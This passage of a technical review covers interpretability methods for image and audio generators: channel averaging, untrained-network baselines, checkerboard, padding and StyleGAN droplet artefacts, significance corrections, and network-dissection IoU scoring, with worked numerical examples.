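Averaging also dilutes the signal from small groups of channels, especially in layers with many channels. A change of 1 in a single channel moves the average by 1/512 (0.002) at layer 1 and by 1/64 (0.016) at layer 4. A class carried by one channel at each layer would therefore look eight times stronger at layer 4, even if that channel's activation changed by the same amount at both. Beguš and Zhou also enlarged each layer's curve by a different factor when they overlaid it on the audio (7 for layer 3 and 10 for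 layer 4 in one plot), so the heights of those curves can't be compared directly.

Averaging can even create a fundamental frequency that no channel has. Suppose one channel follows sin(t) before the ReLU and another follows −sin(t). After the ReLU, each keeps only its positive half, and their average is |sin(t)|/2, which repeats twice as often as either channel. This may be one source of the doubling errors that Beguš and Zhou report in their pitch measurements.

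Their analysis of single channels in layer 4 shows a difference that the average across channels hides. They generated 500 clips with variable 11 at −15 and 500 at 15, averaged each of the 64 channels over the clips, and sorted the channels into two groups by the shape of their averaged activations. One group was active almost only during the [s], while the other was active during the [s] and the rest of the syllable. The first group was nearly inactive in clips without [s].

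Beguš and Zhou found "no specific divergences" between single channels and the average, and consider the average representative of the layer. That seems fair for identifying which sounds are present in a layer, but less convincing for explaining how the layer separates them, since the average can't show that some channels specialise in [s]. However, the clustering method had to return two groups, so its result doesn't establish that the channels fall naturally into two kinds.

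Correlations also don't reflect the overall level of a curve. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers in unsupervised acoustic word classification*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) applied the same averaging to the Q-network of a ciwGAN, which maps audio to code, the reverse of the generator. They compared the [s] of "ask" with the "sh" of "wash" in 120 recordings. At the first layer, the two curves differed in shape. At the fourth, their shapes no longer differed significantly, but one was consistently higher than the other. If a generator also separates sounds by level at some layer, the correlations in the table above would not show it.

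### Words and sounds before the first convolution

Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, looked one step earlier, at the input to layer 1, which has 1,024 channels of 16 time steps each. They trained a ciwGAN on 5,803 recordings of nine English words, and its generator takes nine code numbers and 91 random numbers as input. The fully connected layer scales a separate weight pattern by each input number and sums the results, so each word's code adds its own fixed pattern.

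They fed each of these patterns into the convolutional layers without the random numbers. Each of the nine codes' patterns produced a different recognisable word. The patterns of the random variables that they tried produced no words. The word classes are thus already separate, in a simple additive form, before the first convolution. By contrast, the averaged curves of the other ciwGAN show only a few indistinct spikes at layer 1.

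Different words also share parts of their patterns. Šegedin and Beguš isolated single time steps, each covering 64 ms, and found 12 that produced a vowel on their own. The steps for high vowels, such as the [i] in "greasy", had similar channel values across words and differed from those for low vowels. The second vowel of "carry" was an exception. The training objective does not require this sharing, and if anything, the Q-network's task favours making the words as different as possible.

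A vowel step from "greasy" and one from "suit" can fill three adjacent places in eight ways, and the output began with an [s] in every case, including when all three places held the same step. A step that sounds like a pure vowel on its own therefore also carries the [s] that precedes it in the word.

One test kept 64 channels at a time and set the rest to zero to find out which channels carried which sound. Channels 257 to 320 produced only a vowel, the group starting at channel 641 produced only a hiss, and channels 577 to 640 produced both. An average over all 1,024 channels would merge these groups into one curve. The test used artificial inputs that no latent code could produce. It also grouped channels by consecutive number, so a group that produced both sounds may contain channels that carry only one.

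## Control tests for activation maps

Beguš, Zhou and Zhao warned that a layer's activity can correlate with a sound even in an untrained model. The same problem affects images. Some patterns that look meaningful in an activation map come from the architecture, some from the way layers enlarge and pad their grids, and some from chance, and each cause needs a different control.

### Structure in untrained networks

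In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) fed fixed noise to a convolutional generator with about two million initially random weights, then adjusted the weights until the output matched a single target picture. The network matched a photograph much faster than pure noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled, so stopping early cleans up a damaged picture. On nine noisy colour images, the method scored 31.00 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the original, while two established methods that also need no training scored 31.42 and 30.26.

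The network was trained only on the damaged picture, so its bias toward coherent regions must come from its architecture. This bias concerns low-level structure. Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect the method to fill a large hole in a face, which requires knowledge of what a face contains.

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues, 2019) shows that, while such a network's weights are still random, its output approaches a stationary Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. This is a random surface on which the relation between two points depends only on their offset. It can have smooth blobs of a typical size, but they have no preferred position. A bed-sized blob in a map is therefore weak evidence of learning, much weaker than a blob that follows the bed from sample to sample.

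Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the comparison with random networks into a formal test. They studied image classifiers and saliency maps, which mark the input pixels that matter most to a prediction. In one test they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In the other they trained the classifier on shuffled labels. Some methods, such as plain gradients, gave clearly different maps, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same map with random weights as with learned ones. In a third method's maps, a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the signed rank correlation with the original map had fallen to about zero. An edge detector, which has no learned weights, produced similar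 pictures.

An activation map would pass the random-weights test trivially, because it is the layer's output and changes with the weights. A useful control would check whether the property someone reads off the map also appears with random weights. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, for example, reports a progression from edges to localised responses in one training run, but does not compare it with an untrained network. The edges, at least, may appear without training, since almost any small filter responds differently at a boundary than in a flat region.

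The test result also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation then passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the original procedure on a new kind of classifier and found that the classifier's maps changed considerably.

### Building an untrained baseline for a generator

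In a generator, the randomisation has to start at the layer nearest the latent code. A map at layer 2 depends only on layers 1 and 2, so randomising the weights in layers 3 and 4 would not change it.

A generator that takes a label as input has class differences even before training. Suppose the DCGAN takes ten label numbers alongside its 100 latent numbers, and all its weights are random with standard deviation σ. The latent numbers produce a spread across samples of about √100 × σ = 10σ at a given cell of layer 1, before the ReLU. Changing the label swaps one random weight for another, which typically shifts the cell by √2 × σ = 1.4σ. The standardised difference d is then typically about 0.14, and the largest of the 8,192 cells would reach about 0.55. With enough samples, these differences would pass any significance test even though the generator is untrained. The trained generator's differences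 should therefore be compared with these values rather than with zero.

An untrained generator with no label input doesn't produce images of recognizable classes, such as bedrooms, so one can't average its activation maps by the class of its own images. One can instead group the maps by the class that the trained generator produces from the same latent codes. If the groups differ even in the untrained layers, the class already corresponds partly to a simple pattern in the latent code.

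In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of random language model. One used the weights from before training, and the other used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second kind resembled the trained model more closely, so it is the stricter baseline.

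Their main result concerns sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using a few features from a large learned set. A language model described each feature in words, and a score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, although the gap was wider in small models. At every depth, the features of random models mostly responded to one or a few words or word pieces, while those of trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. A readable description is therefore poor evidence of learning. A trend across layers is better evidence if the random model lacks it.

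*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained but held parts of the autoencoder close to random values. This autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. Measures that use known labels can distinguish trained from random networks more clearly. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes recovered labels with 94% accuracy from a trained language model and 84% from a random one. These studies used text, so the gaps may differ in size for image generators.

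### Checkerboards and borders

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced a common checkerboard pattern in generated images to transposed convolution. If the kernel is three cells wide and its copies are placed two cells apart, output cells alternately receive one and two contributions along each axis. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some cells receive four times as many contributions as others.

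The DCGAN's kernels are four cells wide, so every inner cell receives four contributions. Odena and colleagues note that such networks still show milder checkerboards, because training can produce kernels that recreate the pattern.

A generator with transposed convolution in its last two layers produced a checkerboard pattern before any training. The pattern disappeared when the generator instead enlarged the grid by copying neighbouring values and then applied an ordinary convolution. Checkerboards can also arise during training, so an untrained generator doesn't show all of them. Training against a discriminator whose first layer moved in steps of two produced strong checkerboards in a generator with no built-in tendency towards them.

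Subtracting the class means doesn't necessarily remove a checkerboard pattern. If a channel is stronger for bedrooms, its checkerboard can be stronger for bedrooms too, and in a small map it may look like tiles or woven fabric. Unlike a checkerboard, which stays fixed to the grid, an object's texture should move with the object.

Borders can create a more misleading shape. Many convolutional layers surround their input with zeros to preserve the grid size. Near the edge, some weights multiply these zeros, so a channel's average there differs from its average in the middle. In *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that this difference spreads inward from layer to layer and gives the network information about position. They found the effect in StyleGAN2, the DCGAN and the Progressive GAN. The DCGAN's transposed convolutions have the same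 kind of imbalance. At layer 2, an inner cell receives four contributions per input channel, an edge cell two and a corner cell one.

To show the effect of padding, Xu and colleagues filled StyleGAN2's learned 4×4 input with a single value. The images still had similar structures along their borders. In a version without padding, a uniform colour or pattern covered the whole image.

A position signal shared by all classes can still produce a difference between them. Suppose a normalised channel in an 8×8 map averages 0.7 at the 36 inner cells and −0.9 at the 28 border cells for every class. If the label then multiplies this channel by 1.5 for class A and by 1 for class B, the difference map is 0.35 in the middle and −0.45 around the edge. Class A appears to have an object in the centre, although the label only changed the channel's strength. Averaging the channel over all classes reveals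 the shared pattern.

### How activation maps exposed the StyleGAN droplets

Most StyleGAN images contain a small blob that resembles a water droplet. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found the droplet in all activation maps from 64×64 upwards, even when it was not obvious in the finished image. It grew stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling, since the discriminator should have been able to detect such a regular flaw.

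They suspected the per-sample normalisation, because it erases differences in strength between channels. A large spike gets around this because its size can control how strong the rest of the map is after normalisation. Suppose the values in a 64×64 map have a standard deviation of 1, and 16 of the 4,096 cells jump to 160. The standard deviation of the whole map rises to about 10, so normalisation leaves everything outside the spike about ten times weaker than it would be without the spike.

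When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared. But the code w can amplify some channels tenfold or more, and without a correction, feeding different codes to different layers no longer works properly. They therefore introduced demodulation, which rescales the weights instead of the activations. If w multiplies input channel i by sᵢ, the layer divides all the weights leading to output channel j by

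σⱼ = √(sum of (sᵢ × wᵢⱼₖ)² over all i and k),

where k runs over the positions in the kernel. This is the standard deviation that the output would have if the inputs were independent with standard deviation 1. A spike in the actual map doesn't change σⱼ, so it no longer weakens the other values.

The redesign, which became part of StyleGAN2, removed the droplets from both the images and the maps. The Fréchet Inception Distance for faces barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.39, so researchers would not have found the problem from the usual quality score.

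The rare images without a droplet also support the diagnosis. They make up perhaps one in 1,000 and are severely corrupted. In one example, the droplet failed to form at 128×128, the values overshot at 256×256, and several spurious droplets followed. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also traced the droplets to an architecture that lets activation magnitudes escalate selectively.

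In a class comparison, a droplet can dominate the colour scale and make the rest of the map look black. If its size differs between classes, it can also change the brightness everywhere else. An untrained baseline probably wouldn't show this problem, since the droplets seem to result from training.

### Channels that differ by chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of tests, found "active" brain regions. The paper reproduces this error with a language model with random weights, in which several activation patterns correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% level.

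The same can happen with channels. If a layer has 512 channels and the labels are shuffled, a test at the 5% level will flag on average

512 × 0.05 = 25.6 channels.

If the 512 channels are independent and each has a 5% chance of being flagged, a shuffle would flag about 26 on average, which is enough maps to fill a figure. About 95% of shuffles would flag between 16 and 35 channels, and the probability of flagging none is 0.95⁵¹², or about 4 in a trillion.

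The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 512 ≈ 0.0001. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%. The table compares the two thresholds for 100 independent samples per class.

| | Uncorrected | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| p-value threshold | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Smallest d that passes | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Channels expected to pass by chance | 25.6 | 0.05 |
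| Probability of detecting a true d of 0.4 | 81% | 14% |

The number of tests has to include every map someone looked at, so searching all 960 channels of the DCGAN requires dividing the significance threshold by 960.

Channels are usually correlated, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. An alternative is to shuffle the labels of whole samples, compute d for every channel, and record the largest absolute value. After 1,000 shuffles, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the recorded values. Shuffling this way preserves the correlations between channels because each sample's maps stay together.

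A result that beats chance may still come from the network's architecture rather than its training. In another experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes predicted sentiment better than guessing at every layer of a trained language model, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly reinitialised copies.

### A minimal protocol

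1. Draw 400 latent codes and run each with both labels, reusing any added noise. Without a label input, use equally many classifier-sorted images from each class.
2. Choose channels on 200 of the codes. Compute the reported differences and draw the maps on the other 200.
3. Shuffle the labels 1,000 times and use the largest difference to set the threshold. With matched codes, the two maps from one code belong together, so flip a coin for each code and swap its two labels or leave them.
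4. Repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of channels, on 20 untrained generators. Give their weights the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and run some batches through each to set the stored averages for normalisation.
5. Train the generator at least three times from different starting weights. Compare a summary of each layer, such as the number of channels above the threshold, because channel 37 in one run has no counterpart in another.
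6. Draw the trained, untrained and shuffled results on one colour scale, and cut off extreme values at the same level in all of them.

For step 4, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a p-value that works with few random networks:

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of untrained networks).

If none of the 20 matches the trained generator, p is 1/21, or 0.048. Only step 5 requires more training, and it takes by far the most compute.

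Artefacts that training produces reliably, such as the droplets, can pass all six steps. Exposing them requires changing the suspected part of the network, as Karras and colleagues did with the normalisation. The protocol also cannot find a class that is spread thinly over many channels, or prevent someone from misnaming a channel based on the few images that activate it most.

### Looking before testing

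Researchers need not run all these tests before looking at a map. Karras and colleagues had no statistical test for droplets when they found them, and Odena and colleagues began with a pattern they could see. Both groups then changed the component they suspected and the pattern disappeared, which is stronger evidence than a low p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

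Strict thresholds can also miss true differences. With 100 samples per class, a test with the Bonferroni correction would miss a difference of 0.4 about six times out of seven, as the table shows. Since a generator can easily supply new samples, a loose threshold is reasonable for choosing which maps to examine. If 40 channels pass it, testing only those on fresh samples requires a threshold of 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 instead of 0.0001. With 400 new samples per class, that test would detect a difference of 0.4 more than 99% of the time.

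## Scoring each channel against labelled objects

Control tests can show that a channel responds to something, but not what. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues scored each channel by how closely its active area matches the area of a labelled object, such as a sofa, instead of naming the channel after the few images that activate it most. Scoring every channel in every layer shows the depth at which single channels begin to match objects.

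### From activation map to score

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had developed the method for image classifiers, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Generated images come without outlines, so *GAN Dissection* uses a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class. To score one channel against one class:

1. Generate an image and save the channel's activation map.
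2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold t.
4. Run the segmentation network on the image and mark every pixel it assigns to the class.
5. Repeat for many images (1,000 for the scores below) and add up the pixels.

The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both areas, summed over all images) / (pixels in at least one area, summed over all images).

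Suppose the channel is active at 20 of an image's 64 pixels, the sofa covers 16, and the two areas share 12. Together they cover 20 + 16 − 12 = 24 pixels, so the IoU is 12/24 = 0.5. If a second image has no sofa but the channel is active at 8 pixels, the shared area across both images stays at 12 while the combined area rises to 32, so the IoU falls to 12/32 = 0.375.

The result depends on t. Bau and colleagues choose it separately for each pair of channel and class, using images that they don't use for the score. They pick the t that maximises

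I / H,

where I is the mutual information between the two areas (how much knowing that a pixel is active reduces the uncertainty about whether it belongs to a sofa) and H is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 if the areas are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. In the first image above it is 0.14. If a higher threshold leaves only 10 active pixels, all of them on the sofa, the ratio rises to 0.37 and the IoU to 10/16 = 0.63, so the rule prefers the higher threshold.

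The ratio is high whether a channel is active only on an object or everywhere except on it. A channel that is active everywhere except on sofas predicts them perfectly and has a ratio of 1, but its IoU with sofas is 0. The IoU score therefore misses channels that are inactive on an object and active elsewhere.

Besides the 336 object classes, the segmentation network recognises 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves to find channels that specialise in one part. They name each channel after its best match.

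One channel at layer 3 of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. One at layer 4 of a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Of the 512 channels in each layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables in the first generator, and 65 matched sofas in the second. Measuring how well the whole layer represents sofas therefore requires reading many channels together, not just the best one.

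### Object channels at different depths

The living-room generator is a Progressive GAN with 14 internal layers. The table combines its results with the grid sizes and channel counts that *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives for generators of this type.

| Layers | Grid | Channels per layer | What the channels match |
|---|---|---|---|
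| 1 | 4×4 | 512 | Almost nothing, though two lean towards ceilings |
| 4 to 7 | 8×8 to 32×32 | 512 (256 at layer 7) | Many objects and object parts |
| 10 to 14 | 64×64 to 256×256 | 128, falling to 32 | Materials, edges and colours |

The variety of matched objects peaks at layers 4 to 6. Part of the later decline may be due to there being fewer channels, since layer 14 has a sixteenth as many as layer 6. But fewer channels can't explain why the remaining ones match materials and colours instead of objects.

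The two ceiling channels at layer 1 are weak evidence of an early object class, because a channel that marked only the top of the picture would also tend to match ceilings.

Bau and colleagues (2020) found a similar peak at layer 5 of a network that generates kitchen images. They report that 19 channels in that layer match whole objects, 41 match object parts, one matches a material and six match colours. In a scene classifier, the same method found the most object classes at the last convolutional layer. The peak probably comes earlier in the generator because it still has to turn its objects into coloured pixels, while a classifier only has to name the scene.

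Even a channel with a clear match may cover only some instances of its object. Channel 314 in the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. A threshold on its highest activation correctly separated images with a large window from those without one 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the channel was inactive in some images with large windows, so other channels can probably produce windows too.

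The peak in the middle layers also appears in StyleGAN2 with a different measure. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) computed a gradient map for each channel, which shows where the image would change if the channel's scale changed slightly. They compared this map with the segmented image and counted a channel as local if its map overlapped most with the same class in more than half of 1,000 images, and if the second most frequent class had the most overlap in at most half as many images as the first. In a generator of faces, 1,871 of 6,048 channels were local, mostly for clothes or hair. The counts were 913 for cars and 421 for bedrooms.

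Most of these channels were in several middle layers, with very few in the early or late ones. The measure detects local effects, so it excludes any channel that changes the whole picture. For example, it would exclude an early channel that rearranged the entire room, even if that channel were important.

### Training, architecture and the segmentation network

Bau and colleagues also scored layer 4 of a bedroom generator at several points during training. As training went on, more channels matched objects, the matches covered more object classes, and the average IoU rose.

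They then compared three versions of the Progressive GAN. In the second version, the discriminator also received a measure of how much the images in a batch differ. Channels then matched over 40% more distinct objects, parts and materials. The third version added normalisation across channels at each pixel, which increased the number of channels with a matching class by 19%. But *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that batch normalisation significantly reduced the number of matches in image classifiers.

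Comparisons between generators are confounded because better training also makes the images more realistic, and the segmentation network was trained on real photographs. In bedrooms generated by an older type of GAN, the network reported sky, ground and buildings. To reduce this problem, Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated each channel most, and compared them with real images using the Fréchet Inception Distance. Ignoring channels with a distance of 55 or more removed the spurious classes. Without such a filter, a rise in matched objects during training could be partly due to the segmentation network recognising objects more accurately in more realistic images.

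The segmentation network also makes mistakes on ordinary photographs. Bau and colleagues (2020) report that its average IoU with human outlines is 0.234 for objects, 0.288 for parts and 0.542 for materials. Those averages include rare classes, so it is probably more accurate on sofas and tables. Still, a sofa channel's IoU of 0.29 measures agreement with the segmentation network, whose errors may account for some of the mismatch.

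### Comparing the labels with people's descriptions

Bau and colleagues checked the labels for layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each of the 512 channels, between five and nine people looked at the images that activated it most, with the active area highlighted, and described that area in one or two words. For 201 channels, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

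The scoring method gave 154 of these 201 channels a label with an IoU above 0.05. In 104 cases the label was the same word people had used, and most of the others differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". When other people rated the labels, the majority accepted 149 of the 154.

The check provides little evidence about the 311 channels that people did not describe consistently. The method may have labelled some of those too, but nobody rated those labels. The method also missed 47 channels that people could describe, some because the right class wasn't on its list. One of these responded to the white stripes along the top and bottom of some pictures.

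The five rejected labels are the most informative part of the check. People called one channel "sofa" because its active areas in the top 20 images were mostly sofas, with few ceilings. But across 1,000 images, the active areas were mostly ceilings, and the method labelled it "ceiling".

A channel's IoU label can differ from the one people prefer without either being wrong. Suppose the threshold is 2, and a channel reaches 9 on sofas in 20 images but only 3 on ceilings in 400 others. Someone who looks at the top 20 images sees only sofas. The IoU treats 3 and 9 alike, since both exceed the threshold, so the ceilings dominate the score. The rejected labels may therefore describe the channels' usual behaviour better than the ones people preferred.

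Such channels may be common. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that lowering the threshold changed many labels in classifiers from objects to colours, and concluded that channels recognise different things at different levels of activation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives two clear examples, a channel for paintings and a channel for horses, which both match the colour brown at a looser threshold. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the network, and that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different.

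Even if a channel responds to only one thing, more than one name can also fit all its top images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Anyone who sees only the images that activate it could call it "pet" or "animal". Over all six images in the example, the IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

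Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scoring measures. In the first they removed half of a concept's correct labels, and in the second they added an equal number of false labels to the correct ones. Each time, they checked whether the score fell. The IoU fell for 94% of units in the first test and nearly all in the second. The measure that corresponds to rating top images never fell when they added false labels. IoU was one of five measures that passed both tests, although plain correlation was better at finding the right label for units with a known function (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). Correlation uses the strength of each activation, which thresholding discards.

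### How much a low score means

An IoU of 0.05 is a loose requirement. Two areas of equal size reach it when just under a tenth of each area overlaps the other. When comparing scene types, Bau and colleagues also required the channel's area and the segmented area to agree on at least 75% of pixels, including pixels outside both. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the lower cut-off of 0.04 in *Network Dissection* as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that the best examples there reach only about 0.30. *Network Dissection* defended its cut-off by saying that other values change the number of matching channels but not the ranking of the networks.

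Whether 0.04 is too low depends on how the study chooses the active area. *Network Dissection* always marks the top 0.5% of a channel's values, and Bau and colleagues (2020) mark the top 1%. If the active area covers a share a of all pixels and the object a share b, the highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger. If the two areas are unrelated, the expected overlap is a × b, which gives an IoU of about

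ab / (a + b − ab).

For an object that covers 10% of all pixels, the three studies compare as follows:

| | *Network Dissection* | *GAN Dissection* | Bau and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active area | Top 0.5% of values | Depends on channel and class | Top 1% of values |
| Cut-off for the IoU | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Highest possible IoU | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| IoU of an unrelated channel | 0.005 | 0.053, if its area is also 10% | 0.009 |

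(The first column is approximate, because that study scored each class only on images with labels of the same kind.)

With a fixed top 0.5% or 1%, a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because it is several times the chance level and close to the maximum for a large object. Under the 1% rule, a class that covers more than a quarter of all pixels can't reach 0.04, even if the channel's top pixels all fall inside it. This favours small classes and may be one reason why the kitchen generator has more part channels than object channels, although the classifier had more objects than parts under the same rule.

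In *GAN Dissection*, by contrast, an unrelated channel could pass the cut-off. If the object and the channel's active area each covered 10% of the pixels, chance overlap would give an IoU of 0.053, and the channel would agree with the segmentation on 82% of pixels. When the object is large, a score just above the cut-off is therefore weak evidence of a match. The sofa channel's 0.29 is stronger evidence, since chance would give only 0.08 even if sofas and the active area each covered 15% of the pixels.

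This calculation doesn't account for position. A stricter baseline pairs each activation map with the segmentation of a different image from the same generator. If a "ceiling" channel scores almost as well on these mismatched pairs, it is responding to the top of the picture rather than to the ceiling.

Bau and colleagues (2017) used another control to test whether single channels match objects better than random mixtures of channels do. They rotated the space of activations in a classifier layer, which replaced its 256 channels with 256 random mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information, so the classes remain just as decodable, and the next layer could undo it exactly. But the number of distinct classes with a matching channel fell by 80%. Most of the matches therefore depend on how training assigned objects to individual channels.

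### Small grids and missing names

The absence of object channels at layer 1 could simply be due to the low resolution of its map, which has only 4×4 cells. In a 256×256 image, each cell covers 64×64 pixels. Suppose a lamp covers 32×32 pixels and sits where four cells meet. If the map is enlarged without smoothing, a channel scores highest by lighting up all four cells, which gives an IoU of 1,024/16,384 = 0.06. At layer 5, where each cell covers 16×16 pixels, a channel could score at least 0.44 for a lamp of that size in any position.

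Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* that matching by overlap on faces often fails for small regions such as eyes and for low-resolution layers. They instead measured how strongly each channel's scale affects the pixels of a region, averaged over 10,000 images, and kept the channels for which one region received a large enough share of the total effect. This method does not require enlarging the activation map.

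However, a coarse grid doesn't easily explain why a layer has no channels for large objects. A sofa can easily fill several cells of a 4×4 grid, and layer 3 of the dining-room generator has 31 table channels with a grid of only 8×8. So layer 1 probably lacks sofa channels because of how it represents sofas, but it may lack lamp channels because its grid is too coarse to pick them out.

The method can also miss what a channel represents because its list of classes is limited. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* notes that a channel for "the corner of a room" has no matching class. A channel for the legs of wooden stools may get a low score for "chair" because it does not respond to the rest of the chair. The method also cannot find an object that several channels represent only jointly.

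These gaps may affect some layers more than others. Bau and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge the labels given to interpretable channels in each layer of a classifier. The raters accepted 71% of the labels at the last convolutional layer but only 37% at the first, where the list had too few words for colours and textures. They accepted 91% and 82% of the descriptions written by other people for the same two layers. In a generator, the late layers handle these low-level patterns, so the labels there are probably the least reliable. The check with 512 channels covered only layer 4, so it can't show whether this is true.

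### Scoring with open vocabularies

Newer segmentation networks can outline whatever a user names. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) use one to compute the IoU for any list of words, and for combinations such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". They also divide each channel's activations into five ranges and label each range separately. The channel that people called "sofa" could then get the label "sofa" for its highest range and "ceiling" for a lower one.

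In tests of the method on classifiers, the average IoU for 512 channels of a scene classifier was 0.079 in the highest activation range with automatic outlines and 0.070 with human-drawn ones. In the lowest range, the values were 0.212 and 0.219. The automatic outlines therefore work about as well as human ones. The higher scores for weak activations don't necessarily mean better labels, since weak activations probably cover more of each picture and so overlap more with any object. A longer list of labels also gives every channel more chances to match something by accident, so a random baseline has to use the same list and the same combinations.

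Other methods do not use object outlines. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) takes any set of images and any list of words, and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) replaces the list with candidate labels proposed by general-purpose models. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that methods relating a channel to the presence of a concept do not measure whether the channel activates where the concept appears. This matters more for a generator of one scene type than for most classifiers. If nearly every living room contains a sofa, a floor and a ceiling, the presence of a sofa hardly varies from image to image, and only its location can distinguish a sofa channel from a floor channel.

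*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a method called MILAN, which describes a channel in free text and does use the active areas. Its training data include descriptions by three people each for 3,744 channels of a BigGAN trained on ImageNet and 4,992 channels of one trained on scenes. For a description d and the set E of a channel's 15 top images with their active areas, MILAN looks for a high value of

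log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d).

The first term favours descriptions that people would give for these images. The second favours those that people rarely give for other channels, so "splashes of water" can score higher than a phrase that would fit almost anything.

On four classifiers it was not trained on, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for text similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for dissection. On new channels of the two BigGANs it scored 0.49 and 0.52, but only 0.34 when trained on classifiers alone. It mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and described a channel for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes. Because it uses only 15 top images, it would probably also label the ceiling channel as a sofa.

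*LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine labels over several rounds, adds a stronger test by editing the named object out of pictures and running a classifier on them again. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activation of the corresponding channel close to zero. The test doesn't apply directly to generators, because their channels activate before the picture is produced, so editing the picture can't change the activation.

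*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares channels without using object names. It looks for channels in generators and classifiers that respond to the same regions of the same images, and finds such matches across networks with different architectures and training. A match can reveal a shared pattern that no word list includes, though someone still has to look at the maps to identify it.

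## Decoding classes from all channels of a layer together

Scoring channels one at a time misses a class that several channels carry only jointly, and two channels are enough to show why. Let a be the class, +1 for bedrooms and −1 for living rooms. Let b be something unrelated to the class, such as how brightly lit the room is, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3. Before the ReLU, the channels hold

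channel 1 = (a + b)/√2 and channel 2 = (a − b)/√2.

In each channel the class means are √2 = 1.41 apart, and b gives each class a standard deviation of 3/√2 = 2.12, so the standardised difference d is 1.41/2.12 = 0.67. If b is normally distributed, the best cut-off on one channel classifies 63% of samples correctly, and anyone looking at the two maps would mostly see differences in lighting. But b cancels when the two channels are added, leaving √2 × a, so a linear probe that weights them equally classifies every sample correctly.

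In 74% of samples, the absolute value of b is greater than 1, so one of the two channels is negative. The ReLU sets that channel to zero, and b no longer cancels in the sum. A threshold just below √2 on the sum still classifies 84% of samples correctly, and no other way of decoding these two channels does better. If the image still shows the right room every time, other channels must contain the remaining information about the class.

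The difference between two classes can also be spread over many channels, with little in each. Suppose each of 512 independent channels differs between the classes by only 0.1 standard deviations, enough to classify 52% of samples correctly. A probe that adds up all the channels with the right signs separates the classes by √512 × 0.1 = 2.3 standard deviations and classifies 87% correctly. But the probe has to learn its weights from samples. If it weights each channel by the measured difference between the class means, its accuracy is about 74% with 100 samples per class and about 85% with 1,000.

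### Reading objects with a weighted sum
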